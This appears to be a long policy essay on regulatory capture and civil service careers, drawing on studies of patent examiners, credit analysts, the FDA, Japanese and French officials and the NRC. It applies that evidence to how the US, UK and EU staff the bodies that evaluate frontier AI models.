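This is the strongest evidence of favouritism among the studies of regulators' careers discussed so far, because it compares decisions made by the same person. Its main weakness as a guide to drug or AI evaluation is that the examiner joins the law firm that filed the application, not the company behind the invention. The office's cover sheet has no space to list that company. Patent examiners also decide more or less alone, whereas several FDA staff work on a drug and outside advisers may debate it in public. Evidence from insurance commissioners suggests that favours are easier when one person can grant them, so the effect at the FDA could well be smaller.

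However, the money at stake was modest. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, and a newly qualified patent attorney could make up to $160,000. The pay gap between working as a public evaluator and working for a frontier AI developer is many times larger.

Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may prefer not to annoy someone he is about to ask for a job, but they don't think that examiners and firms strike deals. They also don't recommend banning such moves, since a ban might reduce both recruitment and effort at the office. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites their study as a case consistent with capture, but argues that the value of the revolving door varies by agency.

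### Credit analysts who join companies they rated

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Their analysts often leave for companies whose debts they have rated, or for the investment banks that sell such debts. The grades are useful for research because several agencies often rate the same borrower, and later events show which grades were accurate.

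Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, used the first of these features by comparing departing analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. By this standard, the analysts rated their future employers too generously before changing jobs, but did not do so for the other companies they rated. The effect was small, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

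The main weakness of the comparison is that it can't distinguish favouritism from sincere belief. An analyst may join a company because she believes in it, and that belief would also raise her rating. If she knew something that the other agencies had missed, though, her ratings should have been good predictors of the company's credit quality. Instead, the ratings became less informative, judging by market measures of credit quality. It remains possible that the analysts were sincere but too optimistic.

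Elisabeth Kempf, an economist, compared the accuracy of ratings by analysts who left the rating agency Moody's for investment banks with that of analysts who didn't. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), her summary of the study, sets the rent-seeking hypothesis against the human-capital hypothesis. The analysts who left for banks were more accurate overall. ProMarket reports that, on average, they were also no less accurate when rating their future employers' securities, but that their accuracy on those securities began to decline in their last year at Moody's. Tabakovic and Wollmann, citing an early draft of the study, describe the favour to future employers as about the same size as the one Cornaggia and colleagues found.

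The higher overall accuracy is harder to interpret because, as with the SEC lawyers, employers may have picked people who were already good. The decline in the last year might have come from the analyst losing interest in a job she was about to leave, though that should have affected all her ratings. Both credit studies also concern companies that lose business if investors stop trusting their grades, a market pressure that government evaluators don't face.

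### Accurate in general, lenient to one company

Kempf's analysts could be both more accurate than their colleagues and too lenient towards a future employer because accuracy across many cases builds a reputation with every possible employer, while leniency in one case pleases only the employer concerned. That leniency does little damage to an analyst's overall record if the employer accounts for few of her cases.

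Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical analyst gets 20% of her ratings wrong. A colleague who hopes to join a bank works harder and gets 12% wrong, except when she rates that bank's own securities, where she gets 40% wrong. If 5 of her 100 ratings are for that bank, her expected number of mistakes is

0.12 × 95 + 0.40 × 5 = 13.4

She is still clearly the better analyst. But if a share s of her work concerns the bank, her error rate is 0.12 + 0.28s, which exceeds 20% when s is above about 0.29.

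The evidence on patent examiners is similarly mixed. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, but the ones they granted to future employers received far fewer. The SEC lawyers who were tough in court before joining specialist defence firms don't contradict this, because none of them joined a firm they had faced in those cases.

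An AI evaluator is much more likely to be above the 29% threshold, because there are only a few frontier developers and one of them could easily account for a third of her cases. If she would be happy to work for any of them, as the patent examiners apparently would have been for several firms in one neighbourhood, nearly all her work concerns possible employers. One lenient mistake about a dangerous model could also do more harm than many accurate reports on harmless models could offset.

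Her managers would find the problem hard to detect because her average accuracy might be excellent. They would have to compare her results for one developer with her results for others. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions to analyse, but an AI body may complete only a few dozen evaluations a year. A more practical check, which Cornaggia and colleagues relied on, is to have someone with no prospect of working for the company assess the same thing separately.

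### The FDA since the cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many FDA employees, and others took offers of early retirement. These departures, rather than reviewers leaving for better pay, account for most of the agency's recent staffing troubles. The FDA lost several thousand people, a significant part of its workforce, according to Califf (2026), in *Federal Service*, though the exact total is unclear. Robert Califf led the FDA under Presidents Obama and Biden and is a critic of the cuts. He recalls emails from former staff who had received excellent performance reviews and then lost their jobs through an anonymous message from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office.

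The agency is now trying to hire again. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, even though it has special authority to pay scientists more than the normal federal scale allows. Its drug and biologics divisions are rebuilding, and companies are finding it harder to deal with them. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* describes remaining staff who feared that a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs.

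The FDA's leadership has been just as unsettled. Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner in May 2026, after Makary resigned. The White House nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent post in August and withdrew her name in November. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who had once worked in the FDA's medical devices division, would take over as acting head. Some analysts now expect the FDA to go without a permanent commissioner for the rest of the president's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

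Senior officials have also continued to move between the agency and industry. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who directed the FDA's drug centre, held senior industry posts before joining the agency and returned to Pfizer in February 2025. Kennedy had promised to close the revolving door, but George Tidmarsh, his choice for the same job, also came from industry. Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close* quotes the health department as saying that Tidmarsh had given up all his industry roles.

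The effect of the losses on the quality of reviews is harder to judge. Califf believes that the FDA's fundamental decision-making is intact, and the agency is mostly meeting the deadlines it agreed with companies in return for their fees. But in his view, the losses have deprived companies of much of the advice that seasoned FDA experts used to give them during the long process of developing a drug. They have also depleted the teams that inspect factories and monitor products already on sale.

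Califf's account is plausible because he opposed the cuts and still reports that the core work continues. But an agency can meet its deadlines with weaker reviews, and it may take years to discover a mistaken approval. FDA advisers backed wider use of Seroquel after hearing at the meeting about the risk of sudden cardiac death, and the agency required a warning about that risk two years later. Richard Pazdur, formerly the FDA's top cancer official, said in June 2026 that the agency was at a critical juncture (Vinluan, 2026, *Former FDA Officials*).

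The layoffs may also change how the remaining reviewers think about industry jobs. Califf writes that most of those laid off had accepted lower pay. They presumably did so in return for more security than a company would offer. By Gailmard and Patty's argument, a reviewer who thinks she could be dismissed soon has less reason to learn things useful only inside the agency. She also has more reason to stay on good terms with drug companies, even if she would rather keep her current job.

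## Have closed career services kept their skill and independence?

A closed career service offers security in return for lower pay, and the FDA's layoffs broke that bargain. An official who expects to spend thirty years at a regulator will still be there when a lenient decision goes wrong. She deals with the same companies repeatedly, so she can remember what they promised and check whether they did it. Tenure protects her from ministers, and she has no next employer to please. If her colleagues take pride in the work, she earns their respect by being right about hard cases.

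All of this assumes that she stays with the subject as well as the employer, and that she retires from the service instead of moving to a company at 55. In several of the best-known career services, one or the other assumption is false.

### Merit hiring or a career for life?

*Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999), by the sociologist Peter Evans and the economist James Rauch, is the best-known attempt to measure what career bureaucracies achieve. Evans and Rauch asked experts on 35 developing countries how the main economic agencies had recruited, promoted and paid their officials between 1970 and 1990. They combined the answers into a "Weberianness" score, after Max Weber, the German sociologist who described the ideal of a rule-bound career bureaucracy. Countries with higher scores grew faster, even after Evans and Rauch allowed for each country's initial income and education. Singapore, South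 Korea and Taiwan scored near the top.

That score combines entrance examinations with long careers, so it can't show which mattered. The experts also knew which economies had boomed, so they may have rated those countries' officials more favorably.

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (2000), Rauch and Evans built separate indexes for merit recruitment (whether senior officials had passed an examination or at least held a degree), internal promotion and job stability, and pay. They compared these with the ratings of corruption, delay and administrative quality that risk-rating firms sell to investors. Merit recruitment had the strongest link to good ratings, followed by internal promotion and stability. The evidence on pay was unclear.

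Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell (2012) built on this work in *The Merit of Meritocratization*, a study of 52 countries, including rich ones. Countries that hired officials on merit had less corruption, even after adjusting for many political and economic differences. Career stability, internal promotion and competitive pay had no significant effect of their own. Their explanation is that officials who owe their jobs to a politician have a shared interest with that politician in hiding scandals, since both lose if one comes out, while officials and politicians with separate careers can expose each other.

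So merit hiring seems to account for most of the effect, and a porous system can hire on merit too. New Zealand fills its government posts by open competition and has some of the lowest measured corruption in the world. Italy has a much more closed service and considerably more corruption. These two countries only illustrate the pattern in the larger sample.

These studies are only a rough guide to regulators, though. They mostly treat corruption as bribery and abuse of office, whereas capture can be legal. They also measure whole governments, and an honest civil service can have nobody who understands a reactor or a frontier model. The results weaken the claim that lifelong careers are necessary for clean government, but they don't show whether such careers help a technical regulator.

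### Japan's retiring officials

Japan's ministries promote each year's examination recruits more or less together. Traditionally, when one of them reached the top career post, the others from that year left, often in their fifties, and the ministry found them jobs in companies or public bodies. This form of *amakudari* resulted from the closed career system, because a ministry that promotes by seniority and has few top posts needs somewhere to send the officials it can't promote.

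When a ministry places its own retirees, the incentive to be lenient also extends beyond the individual official. In the American studies, an official might do a favour in the hope of a job for herself. A Japanese ministry that placed its retirees needed ongoing good relations with whole industries, and an official who made trouble for a bank could spoil the prospects of colleagues she had worked with for decades. Comparing one official's decisions with another's could fail to reveal this leniency at all, since everyone in the ministry would have the same reason to go easy.

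Horiuchi and Shimizu (2001) looked for the effect in banking, in *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* Japanese banks often gave board seats to retirees from the central bank or from the Ministry of Finance, which supervised the banks at the time. Horiuchi and Shimizu found that regional banks that took in Finance Ministry retirees tended to hold less capital against losses and build up more bad loans, and concluded that the practice had undermined supervision.

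The ministry may also have sent retirees to banks that were already in trouble, to keep watch or to reassure depositors, which would produce some of the same pattern. Even so, the finding contrasts with Shive and Forster's that American firms became less risky after hiring former regulators. This may be because the American firms chose executives for their skills, while Japanese banks often accepted the person the ministry proposed.

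In 2007, Japan banned ministries from arranging such jobs. Ten years later, investigators found that the education ministry was still arranging them.

### What the Fukushima commission found

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. After conducting more than 1,000 interviews, the commission reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator.

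The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Many of its officials had secure careers on the ministry's general track but spent only two or three years in nuclear safety. The commission found that they lacked the expertise to challenge the utilities, which knew far more about their own plants. It concluded that the utilities were in effect steering the people who were supposed to regulate them.

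Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA at the time of the accident, was an economics graduate. He told the commission that he had left the prime minister's office early in the crisis because he thought someone with a technical background should be there instead.

The commission also found a case in which another body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, depended on the utilities for information. In the early 1990s it was considering whether plants should have to prepare for a long loss of electric power, like the one that later lasted for days at Fukushima. It asked the utilities to draft the reasons why such preparation was unnecessary.

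Jobs in industry were one threat to officials' independence. The economy ministry disclosed in 2011 that 68 of its former officials had taken posts at electricity companies over about fifty years. A former head of its energy agency had become an adviser to TEPCO within months of leaving office. But promotion inside the ministry may have mattered just as much. An official due to return to a department that wanted more reactors had a reason not to close one, even if he never meant to work for a utility.

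Kurokawa criticised the career system in his preface to the Japanese edition of the report. He described elites who rose on a single track according to their year of entry and who had come to see following precedent and defending the organisation as their duty. He linked this to mass recruitment of new graduates, promotion by seniority and lifetime employment, in companies as well as in government. These practices nearly define the closed model, and his criticism undercuts the argument about professional pride, because colleagues who will work together for thirty years can reward loyalty as easily as accuracy.

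An inquiry into one disaster can't show what a differently staffed regulator would have done, and putting NISA inside a ministry that promoted the industry would have been a mistake under any career system. NISA's successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, is separate from that ministry. Its founding law bars staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions for the first five years. The authority still found it hard to recruit, and in 2016 international reviewers advised it to attract more experienced staff and improve their training.

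### France's elite corps

France has a closed service whose officials can move to business, a practice called *pantouflage*, with almost no risk. Its most prestigious officials belong to a corps, such as the Corps des mines for engineers, which takes a few of the top graduates from the state's elite schools each year. Members keep their tenure while on leave, so they can work in business for years and still have the right to return, whereas officials in most countries give up tenure when they join a company.

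Most of the measured effects are on companies. Brezis and Cariolle summarise research by Kramarz and Thesmar and by Bertrand and colleagues on French firms whose chief executives and directors had connections to the state. These firms tended to overpay their bosses and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results. They also had weaker accounts, employed more staff than they needed, and made larger and worse acquisitions. Loyalty among people who share a school and a corps fits these results better than hiring former officials for their ability, which should have led to better performance. But none of this research measures whether French regulators were lenient towards these firms.

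Nuclear safety is a partial counterexample. Members of the Corps des mines have led both the French regulator and parts of the industry, which should strongly favour cultural capture. Yet in 2016, as winter approached, the regulator ordered EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, to shut five reactors early for checks on suspect steel. The following year it accepted a new reactor vessel with a known weakness in its steel, subject to extra inspections and replacement of the lid. The first decision suggests independence and the second suggests leniency, but outsiders can't tell how much the shared background affected either.

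France also had a drug scandal of the kind critics of the FDA fear. Brezis and Cariolle describe the scandal over Mediator, a medicine made by Servier. Prosecutors accused former officials of the French and European drug agencies of improperly allowing it onto the market and later receiving lucrative contracts from Servier. In 2021 a Paris court convicted the company and fined the French agency for failing to act sooner.

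### A career regulator that trains its own experts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is probably the best example of how a career service can build technical skill. It recruits many people from the navy's reactor programme and some from industry, so it is not fully closed at entry, but many of its engineers stay for most of their working lives. It also trains staff at its own centre in Tennessee, which has replicas of reactor control rooms. A new inspector typically needs well over a year of courses and supervised work to qualify.

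The NRC has also placed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They work at the plant every day, can go almost anywhere in it without warning, and see the equipment and the company's records directly. This reduces information dependence more directly than any rule about later jobs could. Working on site also puts inspectors in the same position as the examiners the New York Fed stationed inside banks, and the NRC responds similarly, by limiting their time at one site to seven years. They then usually move to another plant or another part of the agency, which breaks their ties with the company while still using their knowledge of reactors.

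No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC doesn't deserve all the credit, because the industry set up its own inspection body after that accident and has strong financial reasons to avoid another. But the agency has kept a level of skill that NISA never had.

The NRC's record on independence is more mixed. In late 2001 its staff suspected that nozzles in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio might be cracked, and they drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year. After negotiating with the owner, FirstEnergy, the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.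 The staff were skilled enough to see the danger, though not its full extent. As at Silicon Valley Bank, the regulator had trouble turning a suspicion into an order.

After Fukushima, a small team of senior NRC staff produced twelve recommendations for American plants in about three months. That would have been hard without people who knew the history of the rules. Long service had preserved the staff's expertise, but the politically appointed commissioners who run the agency decided what to adopt. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement that plants be able to withstand newly estimated floods and earthquakes.

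Critics of the NRC disagree about which way it errs. Safety campaigners and the Associated Press, in a 2011 investigation, accused it of repeatedly relaxing standards to keep ageing reactors running. Reactor developers and many politicians say it is slow, expensive and too attached to the designs it knows. The second complaint is more relevant to AI. The NRC's engineers spent decades on one family of large, water-cooled reactors whose basic design barely changed, which is about the best case for long careers. The NRC has found new kinds of reactor harder to regulate, and even these change far more slowly than AI models do.

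### Secure careers in short-lived posts

British civil servants are also hard to dismiss, but many don't stay long in any one job. In 1968 a committee led by Lord Fulton complained that the service still followed the philosophy of the amateur, or "generalist", who could supposedly handle any subject. Half a century later, *Moving On* (2019), a report by the Institute for Government, a think tank, found much the same problem. Senior officials often left a post within two years, and the think tank put the direct cost of excessive turnover at £36 million to £74 million a year. Pay is part of the reason, because an official who gets better at the same job usually earns little more and has to move to get a rise.

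The earlier model of institutional knowledge, in which staff learn a quarter of what they don't yet know each year, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half the officials in a unit move to another subject every year and that what they knew is of no use there. Average knowledge in the unit then settles at

0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33

which is lower than the 0.43 for the porous system with an average stay of three years. Nobody has left the civil service, and yet the unit forgets faster than one whose staff keep going off to industry. The generalists don't bring back new technical skill either.

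Rotation stops officials from growing too close to one company, spreads knowledge between departments and gives future leaders a wider view. The NRC gets the first of these benefits by moving inspectors between plants, whereas NISA's officials moved between subjects. For an AI body, the equivalent of the NRC's method would be to switch evaluators between developers every few years while keeping them on model testing.

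| | Entry | Time on the technical subject | Exit | Skill and independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NISA, Japan** | Largely closed | Two or three years for many officials | Back to a pro-nuclear ministry, and sometimes on to a utility | Weak on both |
| **Elite corps, France** | Closed, by academic rank | Varies | Easy, with a right to return | Strong training, with close ties to business |
| **NRC, United States** | Partly open | Often a whole career | Possible, but many stay | Strong skill, but sometimes slow to act against a company |
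| **Generalists, Britain** | Increasingly open | Often under two years | Possible | Secure jobs, with little depth in a subject |

### Taking tenure away from American officials

The United States has recently begun to remove tenure from its closed model while leaving the other parts in place. The *Amended Complaint* (2026) from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower charity that is suing the government, describes how Congress built up tenure. An 1883 law reserved about a tenth of federal posts for people hired on merit through competitive exams. In 1912 Congress required a good reason for dismissal, and in 1978, after the Nixon-era scandals, it passed the Civil Service Reform Act, which still governs the system. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, about 4,000 of some 2.3 million federal employees were political appointees.

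Trump had tried to change this at the end of his first term with a new job category called Schedule F. President Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it on his first day back under the name Schedule Policy/Career. It covers career posts that involve making, advocating or handling policy. On 3 June 2026 he signed an order moving positions into the category. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the order affected close to 8,000 positions, about 97% of them at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* instead counts 8,000 employees in just over 4,800 positions. On either count, the order affected far fewer people than the 50,000 the government had earlier said it might.

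These officials are still career staff, and agencies must still hire them on merit. But they lose the right to advance notice of dismissal and the right to appeal to an independent board, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against most federal whistleblowers, but for people in the new schedule, OPM (2026), the government's personnel office, has made the agencies that employ them responsible for enforcing protections against retaliation. An official who thinks her agency punished her for reporting a danger would have to rely on that agency to put it right.

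The government's case rests on a real weakness of secure tenure, which is that it makes poor performers hard to remove. The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* states that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter think they could do so for serious underperformance. A technical regulator that can't replace people whose skills have lapsed will struggle in a field like AI. Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, told reporters that officials may hold any political views as long as these don't stop them from carrying out lawful orders. He ruled out loyalty tests and promised that agencies would not use the schedule for mass layoffs.

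Opponents have reasons not to take this on trust. The Government Accountability Project's complaint quotes Trump as saying, about firing federal bureaucrats, "It should be all of them" on the day he revived the schedule. OPM had also asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would help advance it. According to AFGE, the union that brought the case, a judge blocked that question in September 2026 because it probably violated freedom of speech.

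The schedule may also grow. In August, the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*), and other agencies were advertising jobs as already in the schedule or planned for it (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). It is hard to tell which regulators the June order affected. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, describes the public documentation as scant.

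Several lawsuits argue that Congress meant the exemption for policy posts to cover only political appointees. None appears to have produced a ruling on the schedule by early December 2026, so it remains in force. Courts have acted more on a broader claim, that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss career staff regardless of civil service laws. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that claim in October and warned that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge pursue a similar challenge (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the government won this argument on appeal, many more staff than the 8,000 could lose tenure.

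The effects of the change are hard to predict from the cross-country studies. Merit hiring mattered most in those studies, and the schedule formally keeps it. Job stability had no clear effect of its own in the study of 52 countries. But Dahlström and colleagues explained their result by the separation of officials' careers from politicians' careers. Officials hired on merit lose that separation if the president's appointees can dismiss them at will. Few countries in the sample probably combined strict merit hiring with dismissal at will, so the data provide little evidence about how the combination works.

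An AI evaluator may or may not fall under such a rule. Someone who only runs tests has a good argument that she doesn't make policy. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the government's guidance defines the category broadly enough to include people who merely work with unpublished regulations or guidance, as senior evaluators often would. Her manager, who decides whether a bad result goes into the report, is even more likely to be covered. If the White House wanted a favoured company's model released quickly, that manager would have much less protection than an NRC engineer had in 2001.

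## How do the US, UK and EU staff the bodies that examine frontier AI?

CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office all recruit specialists for limited periods, so many of the people who examine frontier AI for governments have no tenure. Each body is part of a larger civil service with many permanent staff, but its technical hiring is closer to the porous system than to the closed career service.

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office |
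|---|---|---|---|
| **Power over developers** | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Can demand information and model access, order corrections and impose fines |
| **Budget** | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| **Staff** | Small, with no clear public count | About 200 | Over 140, including 71 in the two main oversight units |
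| **Technical staff** | No clear public count | Over 100 | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit |
| **Contracts** | Appointments extendable to four years, often with a one-year trial | Direct employment, secondments, and appointments without competition for up to two years | Permanent officials, and contract agents for up to six years |
| **Pay** | Grades ZP-IV and ZP-V on the parent agency's scale | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff | EU scales for officials and contract agents |
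| **How outsiders enter** | Direct hiring, for US citizens only | Interviews and technical tests, open to almost any nationality | A standard EU test and an interview, for EU citizens only |

### Legal powers and money

Only the AI Office can force a developer to cooperate. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). In reply to a member of the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said developers would also have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, open their models to the office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

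AISI has to rely on goodwill for access to models. The annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), records that AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 models. But those agreements proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI took 17 days to regain access, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Although AISI is the largest government team in the field, it had no legal means of getting the models sooner.

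CAISI also tests models only with the developers' consent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary, benefits and office costs (an invented figure), the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This isn't evidence of capture, because a developer can have good reasons to want a stronger evaluator, such as faster tests and a clean result that customers will believe.

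The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its funding is £66 million a year. Some of that goes to outside research, including over £27 million awarded to more than 60 teams through one programme. In October the Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million, almost two years of its current funding (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

### CAISSI's temporary experts

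CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Before CAISSI's latest name change, NIST advertised a job evaluating American and foreign models, running machine-learning experiments and building testing software. It used direct-hire authority, which lets agencies skip much of the normal hiring process for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under this authority, NIST doesn't rate and rank qualified applicants or give veterans preference.

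Applicants to CAISI needed work experience in machine learning or software engineering, and a degree could not substitute for it. This is the reverse of how a closed career service recruits. CAISI gets people who can already do the work, and NIST can extend their appointments to four years without another competition.

New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless NIST certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". NIST can consider the agency's interests and the government's goals as well as their performance. An evaluator who found something awkward about a favoured company's model in her eighth month would still need that certification to stay. She would have even less protection than the career officials whom the Trump administration moved into Schedule Policy/Career.

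She must also file a financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting, and again every year. The form lets ethics officials, but not the public, check whether she owns shares in a developer.

CAISSI has a flexible way to hire but has recently made little use of it. Its careers page lists six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. When NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026, none of them was hiring (NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*). People could still apply for a research associateship run through the National Academies, which takes applicants in February and August.

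NIST's page gives no reason for the pause. It came while CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave for the White House. Whatever the cause, a pause does harm in a fast-moving field. At the rate of decay assumed earlier, a team with no new arrivals and no retraining would lose half its frontier skill in a year. Daily work on new models would slow that loss, if developers kept supplying them.

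### AISI's exceptions to the rules

British departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without an open competition, as long as each job and selection process met agreed conditions, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission monitored this pilot, expanded it and then offered the same approach to other organisations.

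Georgia Gould, a government minister, told Parliament that the UK civil service can appoint specialists without competition for at most two years (Gould (2025), in *Civil Servants*). The Civil Service Commission justifies these appointments on the grounds that the civil service struggles to recruit in some fields, and gives AI as an example (*Exceptions to recruitment on merit*).

The cross-country studies of bureaucracy found that low corruption was associated with merit hiring more than with lifelong tenure. AISI has dropped open competition for some posts but still tests merit, and its tests for technical staff are demanding. They usually include one or two skills assessments, such as a coding task, and two to four interviews (AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*). The greater risk is that staff who came from developers recruit people they already know. The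 Civil Service Commission publishes each exception to open competition for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above, so outsiders could not use that list to trace where most evaluators came from.

AISI also pays digital and data staff outside the normal framework. Most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for researchers who work on controlling AI agents. Each salary combines an ordinary civil service base with a "technical allowance" that brings it closer to market pay. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The government pays its 28.97% pension contribution only on the base. At the top level, that comes to about £21,600, compared with £42,000 if the contribution covered the full salary. This arrangement suits people who want cash now and expect to leave soon better than people planning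 a career there.

The top of the range has not changed since 2025. An advert from that year, preserved as JobLeads' *Research Engineer*, also gave a highest total of £145,000, with a base of £68,770. AISI has since raised the base by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. This slightly improves the employee's pension, but the total buys less than it did in 2025.

Some AISI staff are on secondment, meaning that another employer has lent them. If an AI developer lent an evaluator, she would know from the start that she was due to return to that company. AISI mentions secondments in its job adverts but doesn't name the lenders.

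Much of AISI's technical leadership came from developers through permanent moves. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, while CAISI requires US citizenship and the AI Office requires EU citizenship. However, some AISI jobs need security clearance, and the higher levels of clearance usually require years of residence in Britain. An interviewee in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* lists slow vetting, pay and rigid promotion among AISI's obstacles.

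The UK AI Security Institute was still recruiting in October 2026, with eight openings listed. At least four of these were standing invitations to express interest, so the contrast with CAISI is smaller than it would be if all eight were specific vacancies.

### Two leaders, two prices

In June 2026 AISI advertised for two people to run the institute as equals. The director would handle policy, national security and operations. The chief research officer would set the scientific direction and deal with researchers at AI developers.

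| | Director | Chief research officer |
|---|---|---|
| **Salary** | £100,000 to £162,500 | £230,000 to £240,000 |
| **Minimum expected stay** | Three years | One year |
| **What the job most needs** | Experience of running a complex organisation and advising ministers | A substantial record of original research in frontier AI |

The salaries and terms come from the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer*. They show how differently the government has to treat frontier skill and institutional knowledge. It offered at least £67,500 more a year for the research post than for the director's, and asked for a third of the commitment. Even that commitment is only an expectation, which the contract doesn't enforce. At the bottom of the salary range, the director would run an organisation of about 200 people and earn less than many of its engineers.

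### How large is the pay gap?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri confirm that AISI pays less than the private sector, but they don't say how much less. The gap is hard to measure reliably because developers pay partly in shares, whose value depends on when an employee joined and whether she can sell them.

To attract a leading researcher as chief research officer, the government advertised a salary of at least £85,000, or 59%, more than its best-paid evaluators earn. The difference is partly because a chief research officer manages more people and has more responsibility. But the government probably didn't offer more than it thought necessary, and developers may well pay more than £240,000 to people much less senior.

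The value of the gap to a particular evaluator is easier to work out once she has an offer. At AISI's top technical level, salary and pension contribution together come to about £166,600. If a developer offered a package worth D pounds a year, she would gain

D − £166,600

by accepting. With an invented offer of £400,000, the gain is about £233,000 a year. Conduct that raised her chance of such an offer by ten percentage points would then be worth £23,300 to her for each year in the new job. Every further £100,000 on the offer adds another £10,000.

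Pay at CAISI is even harder to compare, because performance affects where someone's salary falls within a NIST grade. For comparison, the top of the main federal pay range was $195,200 in 2025. A developer paying twice that would still be paying less than the $600,000 in the earlier example.

### What Geoffrey Irving got from the job

People do take these pay cuts. Irving, who took one when he left Google DeepMind, explained why soon after starting at AISI in April 2024. He thought that AI safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that too few senior researchers were helping governments respond. He had also come to find safety work at a developer "uneasy to live in", because the same work speeds up AI progress (Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*). All but one of the people he asked for advice thought he should go to AISI.

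Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalled that he spent part of his first few days checking the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He helped to start a team working on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. At first he spent about 80% of his time on safety case research and 20% on general advice. By the end he spent 80% advising most of AISI's research teams and the rest on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

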